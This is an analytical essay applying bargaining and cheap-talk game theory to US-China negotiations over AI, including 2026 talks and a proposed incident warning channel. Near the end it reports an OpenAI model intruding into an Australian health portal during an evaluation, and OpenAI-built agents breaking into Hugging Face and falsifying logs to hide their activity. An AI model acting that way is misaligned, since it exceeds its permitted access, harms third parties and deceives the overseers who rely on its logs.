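# Deception and hidden information in negotiations over advanced technology

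## Private information in bargaining between states

States and companies that bargain over a powerful technology have what game theorists call private information, meaning things they know about themselves that the other side cannot directly observe. A government has some idea how advanced its laboratories' work is, how much damage it would accept rather than give way, and whether it intends to keep the agreement it is about to sign. A party can often get better terms by hiding or misstating such information. The other party knows this, so it has reason to doubt even a true statement. The same problem arose in arms talks over battleships and now arises with artificial intelligence (AI).

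Most of the theory comes from the study of war, and writers on AI now borrow from it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, an analysis for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China to build AI with broadly human capabilities as a series of strategic interactions. Work of this kind usually starts from a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon set out three decades earlier.

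### Why talks fail when agreement would be cheaper

War is destructive and usually ends in a settlement, so both sides would have done better to adopt that settlement at the start. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they don't, and found that most of the standard explanations do not answer this. The lack of a world government to restrain states, or a state's expectation that it will gain more from war than it loses, may explain why fighting looks attractive, but not why the state could not get as much by bargaining.

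In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and B takes everything otherwise, and the fight costs them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is therefore worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A, which will accept any larger share. B will let A have anything up to p + c<sub>B</sub>. The settlements between those two limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, so a higher combined cost of fighting leaves more room to agree. Fearon gives the example of two sides dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31.

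In talks over technology, "fighting" can mean whatever follows if the talks fail, whether war, an embargo or an unrestrained race, provided both sides lose something that an agreement would have saved. The model also assumes that neither side likes risk for its own sake and that the parties can divide the prize. Fearon considered indivisible prizes a possible cause of war but thought them rare, because states can usually balance a deal with money or concessions on other matters.

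Overconfidence can prevent two sides from agreeing on how to split the $100. If both are sure they will win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give both that much. But two rational parties with the same evidence ought to arrive at the same odds, so a lasting disagreement implies that at least one of them knows something the other does not. Sharing that information would leave both better off, so Fearon asks what prevents them from doing so. His first explanation is that each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. He also argues that the two sides may fight even without hidden information, because a party may be unable to bind itself to a promise.

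### A worked example

Suppose the prize is again worth 1 and conflict lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A does not know whether B is weak or strong. Game theorists call this kind of hidden characteristic a player's type.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value of fighting to B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of fighting to A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Shares for B that suit both sides | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

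A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. Only two offers make sense. If A offers 0.5, both types accept and A keeps 0.5 for certain. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and leaves A with 0.8, while a strong B fights and leaves A with 0.3. If q is the probability that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q to A, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6.

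Suppose A puts the chance of a strong B at 40%. The low offer is worth 0.6 to A on average and the safe one 0.5, so A takes the risk and makes the low offer. Talks then fail 40% of the time, and each failure wastes 0.2, even though both sides would have done better with a split that gave B 0.6 than by fighting. Neither side has made a mistake, because the outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its own conduct alone.

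A strong B cannot fix this by saying that it is strong. If A believed the statement and raised its offer to 0.5, a weak B would say the same thing to gain the extra 0.3. A would therefore learn nothing from the statement and go back to offering 0.2. Fearon proved more generally that when an announcement does not itself change anyone's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B announces (so long as A does not choose its demands at random), and the risk of war stays the same. To be believed, a strong B must do something that a weak B would not want to copy, usually because it requires a sacrifice.

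Fearon's historical case is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect, because Berlin expected Russia to say the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany had also secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, while its chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this deception may have kept the British foreign secretary from seeing the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

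Strong states also have reasons to hide their capabilities. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Most historians who have examined the case think that Japan would have compromised over Korea and Manchuria if Russia had done so. But Russia had no reason to believe an unsupported claim about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

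The 1914 and 1904 cases do not support the theory equally well. In 1914 the hidden quantity was mainly resolve, meaning how much a party will endure rather than give way, and Fearon found that leaders often revise their estimates of a rival's resolve during a crisis. In 1904 it was military capability. Fearon conceded that the theoretical logic for capability had not been worked out, and that he knew of no clear instance in which leaders took a rival's firmness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. If hidden strength were often decisive, diplomatic records should contain such instances. He concluded that honest differences of judgement about a complicated world may affect estimates of power more than secrets do.

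### Promises that nobody can rely on

Fearon's other mechanism is the commitment problem. One state doubts another's promise because the other will later have reason to break it, and no court can force states to keep their promises. This problem can arise even when the states understand each other perfectly.

One version arises from the advantage of surprise. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher when it strikes first than when B does. Then, under any division of the prize, at least one side would do better by attacking without warning. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every peaceful division by themselves. He thought it more plausible that they narrow the bargaining range and so make the problem of hidden information harder to solve.

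The case closest to technology is bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both governments had wanted to avoid. An agreement that leaves one country ahead in AI has the same weakness if the lead lets that country reopen the terms. A declining state can also decide to attack early because it fears what a stronger rival will later demand.

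*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms, private information and commitment problems, to the approach of superintelligent AI and rates the commitment problem as more dangerous. No case yet exists to test that ranking. It still matters in practice, because better information can reduce the problem of private information but does not make a promise credible when everyone already knows the state will want to break it.

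### Whether a better negotiation would help

In the worked example, A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A different procedure, such as several rounds of talks or mediation, might lead the parties to reveal their private information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, examined all such procedures at once using a theorem called the revelation principle. By this theorem, a simpler procedure, in which each party reports its type and has no reason to lie, can reproduce any outcome that a bargaining procedure produces in equilibrium. If no such truthful procedure guarantees peace, then no procedure does. Fey and Ramsay also required that either side be able to reject a settlement and fight.

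Whether bargaining can guarantee peace between states depends on what information is private. When the odds of victory are common knowledge and only the costs of fighting are private, some bargaining procedure can always guarantee peace. An arbitrator could propose dividing the prize according to the known odds, and neither side would gain by fighting, however low its costs. When strength is private, peace can be guaranteed only if the combined costs of conflict are high enough.

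The worked example shows why. For peace to be certain, a strong B must receive at least 0.5. A weak B can copy whatever a strong B does in negotiations, so it must also expect at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.5 for A. But A can fight instead, with an expected payoff of 0.6(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.6 − 0.3q. That is more than 0.5 whenever q is below one third. In Fey and Ramsay's terms, the threshold is 0.3(1 − q), and the joint costs of 0.2 are below it for the same values of q.

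So three ranges of belief need separating:

- If q is below one third, no form of talks can guarantee peace.
- Between one third and 0.6 the procedure decides. Left to name its own terms, A gambles on the low offer, but an arbitrator who proposed an equal split, with fighting as the only alternative, could obtain both acceptances.
- Above 0.6, A offers 0.5 without any help.

An outside power can also close the gap with a subsidy. At q = 0.2, A needs 0.54 and a strong B needs 0.5, which together exceed the prize by 0.04, so a subsidy of that size would be enough. This is small, but Fey and Ramsay note that the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize when conflict does little damage.

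The theorem rules out a guarantee of peace but doesn't establish how likely war is, and the probability may be very small. It also depends on a weak state being able to imitate everything a strong one does during the talks. If B could let inspectors measure its strength, a weak B could no longer pass as strong, and the theorem would not apply. Where it does apply, a strong state can expect better terms than a weak one only in negotiations that carry some risk of war.

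### What the theory can predict

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepted most of Fearon's reasoning but argued that it limits how well particular wars can be predicted or explained. Everything A knows about B already goes into A's estimate of q, and so into the offer. Whether the offer fails then depends on what A could not know. An observer with no better information than A cannot tell which crises will end in war, and explaining a particular war becomes like explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view the theory is better at predicting peace. It can identify the many pairs of states that have no quarrel, or no means of fighting over one, but it is much less able to predict which of the remaining pairs will fight.

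Gartzke went further and claimed that the remaining states should fight about half the time, but that figure does not follow from his own example. In it, A and B dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20 and cost B a privately known amount between zero and an upper limit of at most $50. Gartzke has A set its demand for the average opponent. If the limit is $50 and every cost is equally likely, A demands $75, B refuses half the time, and A's average return is $52.50. A would do better to demand $65, which B would refuse only 30% of the time, for an average return of $54.50. The risk of war depends on A's costs and the distribution of B's, so it need not be one half.

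The central objection still holds after the correction. Private information is always present in international politics, so its presence cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Fearon anticipated this objection and called it correct, but he replied that researchers have to identify the mechanism before they can ask which conditions trigger it. The worked example partly supports him. Nobody can tell whether a given B will fight, but the example shows that the risk of war rises with q up to 0.6 and then disappears, because A stops gambling at that point.

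Gartzke also doubted that the commitment problem is a separate cause of war. If two states fight because neither can trust the other's future restraint, he asked, how does fighting restore that trust? Some settlement eventually ends the war, and states that foresaw it could have signed it at the outset. He concluded that such wars are either caused by uncertainty or are rare fights to the finish. His argument is weaker where fighting removes the cause of the war, for instance by destroying the programme that was about to shift the balance of power. Gartzke would reply that the attacker, now the stronger party, has the same trouble promising restraint.

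### What a party can hide, and how

Negotiators can be uncertain about four things. The first is capability, or what the other side is able to do, which appears in the models above as the odds of winning. The second is resolve, or how much the other side would endure, which appears as the cost of fighting. The third is intention, or how a party would use any power it gained. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes intention the hidden type in a race for advanced AI. One state may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on its rival, and only that state knows whether it would use the lead to override the rival's sovereignty. Unlike the defender in Fearon's model, which wants to prove that it would fight, the leading state wants to prove that it would hold back, because a frightened rival may attack before the lead is complete.

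Compliance is whether a party is keeping an agreement it has made. It is in principle the easiest of the four to check, because the treaty specifies what to look for. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that would expose other secrets, and that this risk grows as a technology becomes more integrated into the country's military and economy. Intention is the hardest to check. Laboratories and weapons leave physical traces, but a plan for using an advantage leaves few before the advantage exists, and a new government can change it.

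A party can mislead about any of these in several ways. For example, a state that has promised to limit its AI training may be running an undeclared data centre. It may lie by denying that the site exists. It may tell a misleading truth by giving accurate figures for only its declared sites when asked for its total. It may conceal the site by disguising the building and its power supply. Or it may stage evidence, such as by leading visitors through an idle hall. Bethmann's show of interest in mediation was also staged evidence, because he meant it to persuade London of a purpose he did not have.

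All of these are strategic deception, which means causing another party to hold a false belief in order to change what it does. Ordinary secrecy stops short of that. States rarely publish their war plans, but their rivals know that the plans exist and can allow for not having seen them when making offers. Concealment becomes deception when the hider counts on the other side drawing a wrong conclusion, as when a government leaves a site off a list that it has sworn is complete. Japan in 1904 is a borderline case. One historian whom Fearon cites thought that Russian contempt for the Japanese army might have come partly from a deliberate policy of concealment, but any careful general staff would keep quiet about its own strength anyway.

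### What is particular to AI

An AI system's capability is harder to observe than a battleship, which takes years to build and then sits in a harbour. The capability is in software, which its owner can copy and move without any visible sign. Outsiders can observe some of the inputs, such as large data centres and purchases of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), but they learn much less about the results. Two identical buildings may hold a breakthrough and a failed experiment, and satellite photographs do not reveal a better training method.

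Access to the system would not remove all doubt. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that this makes information failures more likely. He is writing about conflict between humanity and AI systems, but two governments trying to assess each other's programmes face the same difficulty. That difficulty also puts them in the worse of Fey and Ramsay's two situations, where each side's strength is hidden.

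*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that when bargaining between AI agents breaks down over private information, the cause is the parties' incentives, so making the agents more capable may not prevent these breakdowns. A weak B would still gain 0.3 by passing for a strong one, even if it were a better negotiator.

AI fits the standard model badly in one respect. In Fearon's model, B knows its own type, but a government bargaining over AI may not know its own. Companies develop many of the most advanced systems and see the test results and research plans before any ministry does. A firm that wants subsidies, or wants to avoid regulation, has its own reasons to distort what it reports. Its government may then repeat a false claim abroad in good faith, so a rival judging that claim has to consider the company's motives as well as the state's.

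## When a statement that costs nothing can be believed

In the worked example, a strong B gains nothing by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it at once. Yet governments put great effort into talking to each other and studying the replies, which suggests they sometimes learn something. Talk fails in the example because both types of B want A to make the largest possible offer. A listener has more reason to believe a speaker who would want a different response if the truth were different.

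### How a conflict of interest blurs talk

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey in that situation. Their model has a sender, who knows a fact t, and a receiver, who does not. The sender makes a statement, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver wants the action to match t, while the sender wants it to be higher, at t + b, so b measures their conflict of interest.

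Suppose a government has tested a new kind of AI system and knows its danger, t, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival is building the same kind of system and has to decide how strict its precautions should be. The rival's best level of strictness is also t. The first government would suffer from an accident too, but it gains when precautions slow the rival down, so it prefers a stricter level, t + b. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the strictness it wants and the strictness the rival chooses. Before they talk, the rival considers every value of t equally likely.

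When b is 0.1, the rival cannot believe any exact figure. If the danger were 0.5 and the rival took figures at face value, the sender would report 0.6. If the rival expected this and subtracted 0.1, the sender would report 0.7, and this cycle of inflation and correction would have no natural end.

A vaguer statement can work. Say the sender reveals only whether the danger lies below or above a cut-off, a. The rival responds with the middle of the range it is told, which is a/2 for the lower range and (1 + a)/2 for the upper one. For the sender to have no reason to lie, a sender who finds the danger exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two responses. That sender wants a + b, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

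a + b = ½[a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The rival chooses a strictness of 0.15 if told that the danger is below the cut-off, and 0.65 if told that it is above. A sender who knows that the danger is 0.2 wants a strictness of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below 0.3". A sender who knows that the danger is 0.4 wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above 0.3". At b = 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero, the lower range disappears, and nothing the sender says is credible.

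The same reasoning applies to more than two ranges, each of which must be 4b wider than the one below it. The smaller b is, the more ranges fit between 0 and 1. The last column gives the variance of t, a measure of the rival's uncertainty.

| Conflict of interest, b | Ranges the sender can tell apart | Cut-offs | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
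| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |

Parties with closer interests can communicate more precisely, and even a moderate conflict of interest leaves room for useful communication. When a sender is known to want more caution from its rival, the ranges it can credibly report are narrowest at the low end, so it conveys more by admitting that a danger is small than by warning that it is large.

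Vagueness hurts the sender as well. With b at 0.1, its average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the sender could commit to reporting the exact figure. The sender would gladly make that commitment before running its tests, but once it had the result, it would want to exaggerate.

The table shows the most that talk can achieve, and two governments may achieve less. If the receiver ignores everything it hears, the sender has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. The two also have to agree on what "below 0.3" means, and the receiver has to know b. A receiver that suspects the sender mainly wants to slow it down will estimate b at above 0.25 and stop listening, even if the true figure is much lower.

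### Reputation as a bond

Anne Sartori proposed one way for a state to bind itself to honesty in *The Might of the Pen* (2002), and developed it in her book *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). In her model, states face each other in repeated disputes. If a state threatens to fight and then backs down when challenged, others see that it bluffed and disregard its threats for some time. Making a statement still requires no sacrifice at the time, but a lie may harm the state later. To avoid this, states often concede minor issues honestly so that others will believe them on more important ones.

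Suppose a bluff would gain a state 0.3 today, the amount a weak B gained by passing for a strong one. Being believed is worth 0.05 to the state in each later dispute, and it values each dispute at 90% of the one before, so its reputation is worth 0.45 in total. If others would expose the bluff 80% of the time, the state would lose an average of 0.36 in reputation by lying, more than the 0.3 it would gain, so it does better to tell the truth. But if it valued each dispute at only 80% of the one before, the expected loss would fall to 0.16 and it would bluff.

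Sartori's main historical case is the Korean War. In early October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington did not believe him, and Chinese forces entered the war later that month. Sartori attributes the disbelief to China's failure to carry out earlier threats over Taiwan. The case does not isolate the effect of China's reputation, though, because American officials also distrusted the ambassador who relayed the message.

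Concern for reputation does little to keep governments honest in a negotiation that may be the last important one. A government that expects advanced AI to give one side a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to protect its credibility, since the winner will not need anyone's trust afterwards and the loser may have nothing left to bargain with. Reputation should matter more in frequent negotiations over smaller matters, where a false statement is discovered within months and the same officials meet again.

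Robert Trager argued in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that private statements can be informative even when states don't expect a long future of dealings with each other. A state that receives a threat may respond by arming, looking for allies or treating the sender as an enemy. A government that cares little about the issue will not risk that response, so its willingness to make the threat is evidence of its resolve. In a later book, *Diplomacy* (2017), Trager added that the size of a demand can also be informative. A state that asks for a great deal gives up a smaller concession that the other side might have made readily, so a state that would be content with the smaller concession has reason to ask only for that.

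Trager's argument suits a one-off bargain better than Sartori's does, because the listener can react before the matter is settled. But it requires that the listener could still respond with more hostility. If two states are already racing as fast as they can, a threat can provoke little further reaction and therefore conveys little. Russia's warning of July 1914 may have failed partly for this reason, since Berlin was already backing Austria.

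### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, mostly through statements that neither could check. President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm exports but does not mention AI.

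US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent openly discussed the ongoing talks that month. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports his view that they would not be taking place if China were ahead. The fact sheet advertised gains for American workers, farmers and industry, none of whom would benefit immediately from a promise to hold talks.

In July the United States and China were planning AI talks for September, before a visit by Xi to Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*,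 the agenda excluded controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving chips out made sense in Crawford and Sobel's terms, because the two governments' interests conflict sharply over chips, and including them would have given each side more reason to distort what it said about accidents.

Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced two agreements, both of which China confirmed. One is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and the other is a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work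 on military crisis communications.

On 10 November, Bessent explained more fully what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, but warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

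Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the dialogue. It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The American statements of 20 November concerned the leaders' own conversation and did not report a separate session or give an opening date for the channel. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

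### Two accounts of the same meetings

When a government publishes its account of a meeting, it addresses the other government, its own public and its companies at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second listener can make a speaker either more honest or less so. A government that exaggerates a concession to please voters risks a public denial from the other government, though the other government may let the exaggeration pass if it prefers a friendly atmosphere to an accurate record.

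The name of the technology is a harmless example. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint reported that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said that China "respects the US side's wording", while its own statement called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing thus avoided adopting the term without contradicting Trump.

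The difference could matter if anyone had to apply the agreement. The American text provides a channel for "SI incidents". If an ordinary AI system caused a serious accident, one government might consider it covered and the other might not. The risk is probably small for now, because the Trump administration uses "SI" as a new name for AI in general.

The accounts also differ on how seriously the leaders took AI. After the September summit, Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control, while CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. He also said the leaders had not spent much time on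 AI, though he called the talks lengthy in the same remarks. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing was still presenting the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI three days after the summit ended in Washington.

Trump's suspicion closely fits the example of the exaggerated danger. If he believes that Beijing wants American laboratories to slow down no matter how dangerous their systems are, he learns nothing from a Chinese warning about the risks of AI in general, because Xi would have reason to give it whether or not he meant it.

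The most important difference concerns military decisions. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff (2026) reports his version alongside a line from Xinhua, in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That line does not confirm Bessent's version because it does not mention the armed forces, though China's full account may mention them elsewhere.

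Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A program that rerouted a supply convoy without asking anyone would break the first rule but not the second. In November 2024, Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered far less, but both sides could tell which decision it referred to.

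Such a promise is also hard to test. Each government would like the other to keep humans involved but might want its own forces to react faster than humans can, so a state that planned to break the rule would announce the rule as readily as one that planned to keep it. Trump's position changed without any visible sacrifice. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in November he said that both leaders wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which did require a sacrifice.

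Bessent expected pre-release testing to be on the agenda, but EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list it. There is stronger evidence that the dialogue and the incident channel exist, because both governments announced them in September and had different reasons to slant their accounts.

### Why a warning is easier to believe than a boast

The incident channel is the part of these arrangements best suited to cheap talk. A government that makes a claim about its own capability usually wants the listener to believe it whether or not it is true. But a government that has lost control of an AI agent wants the other side to shut the agent out and not to retaliate, and it would have no use for either response if there had been no accident. The listener also wants to shut the agent out and to avoid retaliating for an accident, so the conflict of interest is small.

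A government is also unlikely to invent a warning, because giving one is an embarrassing admission. Warnings often point to something the listener can examine, such as a particular server or stolen password, so the listener soon doesn't have to rely on the government's word alone.

A government that had attacked on purpose would also like to call the attack an accident, but the timing of the claim separates the two cases. A deliberate attacker that gives warning before the victim has noticed anything loses the advantage of surprise. Once the victim has found the intrusion, the attacker loses nothing by claiming it was an accident.

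Some invented figures show how much the timing of a warning matters. Suppose an AI agent from China breaks into an American hospital network. Before considering any message from Beijing, Washington sees a 30% probability that Beijing ordered the intrusion, which is its prior belief. Suppose also that Beijing warns Washington before the hospital notices in 80% of real accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. Bayes' rule then gives Washington's posterior belief, the probability it assigns after taking the warning or the silence into account.

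| | Accidents that lead to an early warning: 80% | Accidents that lead to an early warning: 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an attack after an early warning | 5% | 18% |
| Belief in an attack after silence | 66% | 33% |

When accidents usually lead to prompt warnings, an alert almost removes Washington's suspicion of an attack, while silence raises its estimate of the probability of an attack from 30% to 66%. In the second column, accidents rarely lead to an early warning, perhaps because companies tell their governments too late. Silence then raises the estimate only to 33%, and an alert is less reassuring. If Beijing claims an accident only after the hospital has found the intrusion, the estimate stays at 66% or 33%, because Beijing would make that claim whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

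When a warning channel usually works, an innocent failure to use it can be mistaken for evidence of an attack. In the first column, Washington has learned to expect prompt warnings. If Beijing fails to send one because it does not know about the accident, Washington will consider an attack twice as likely as an accident.

Governments also have reasons to keep real accidents secret. An agent that broke into a well-defended network has shown an ability that its owner may want to hide, and details of the break-in may help the other side copy it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, suggested starting with technical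 exchanges that leave out such details. Leaving them out would make governments more willing to send warnings, but it would also give the recipient less information to check.

### What counts as an incident

By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and warned that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

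The specialists VOA interviewed proposed different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

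An agent that copied files from a government website and did no damage would call for an alert under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold produces more alerts and gives each side more practice in using the channel while the stakes are small, when Sartori's mechanism works best. It also reveals more of what each country's systems can do.

Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that a simple alarm, which a government either raises or doesn't, suits a moderate conflict of interest better than a finely graded report. It also suggests that the two sides cannot set the alarm's threshold wherever they like. Suppose severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the two sides agree to report every incident above 0.5. The receiver matches its response to the severity it expects, but the reporting side wants a response 0.1 below the actual severity.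 If the receiver trusts the agreement, it responds with 0.75 to an alarm and 0.25 to silence. A government with an incident of severity 0.55 wants a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it does better to stay silent.

Governments would not report any incident between 0.5 and 0.6. Once the receiver understood this, it would treat each alert as more serious and respond more strongly, so governments would also stop reporting incidents slightly above 0.6. This process stops at 0.7, so governments would report only incidents above that level, even though the agreement would still specify 0.5.

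Two things could hold the threshold at 0.5. One is a penalty for not reporting an incident, such as the loss of trust when the other side later discovers it. The other is a reporting rule based on facts that leaves no room for judgement. "Any unauthorised access to a government computer" is harder to interpret in one's own favour than "any serious incident", and the victim can often establish afterwards whether the access took place.

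### Companies that report late

A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of, and companies run the systems most likely to cause them. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. Each warning would then go from a company to its government and from there to the rival government. At either step, the sender may want a milder response than the recipient would choose.

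An OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian health portal shows how long it can take for a company and a government to first discuss an incident. The model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to EconoTimes, the company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

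At least ten weeks therefore passed between the intrusion and the warning, including at least ten days after OpenAI knew. A legal duty to report could shorten the delay after discovery, but not the delay before it, which depended on how closely the company was watching its own models. Australia is a close ally of the United States, and the intrusion did little apparent harm. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing might have had all summer to find the intrusion itself and decide what it meant, while Washington, unaware of it, could not have offered an explanation.

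In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what VOA describes as a safety exercise. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, so it could not have warned anyone before Hugging Face went public.

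VOA reported that the agents also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. A government that relied on such logs could unknowingly send its rival a false account, and if the rival's investigators found better evidence, they would have trouble telling whether the account was an honest mistake or a lie. To prevent this, the company would need records that its agents could not alter, as well as prompt reporting.

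## Signals that cost something to send

A government can believe another's warning about an accident without requiring any sacrifice, because both want the same response. When their interests conflict more sharply, a party that wants to be believed has to do something that a liar would not copy. Such an act is called a costly signal. Its cost, whether incurred now or later, is informative about the sender's type only if an honest sender would accept it and a dishonest one would not.

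Suppose a state threatens to fight for an island where it makes most of its advanced chips. A rival wants the island but will leave it alone if it believes the threat. Keeping the island is worth 10 to a resolved government and 3 to an unresolved one. In a war, the state would have an even chance of keeping the island and would lose 4 from the fighting either way. Fighting is therefore worth 1 to a resolved government and −2.5 to an unresolved one, which would rather give up the island for a payoff of zero.

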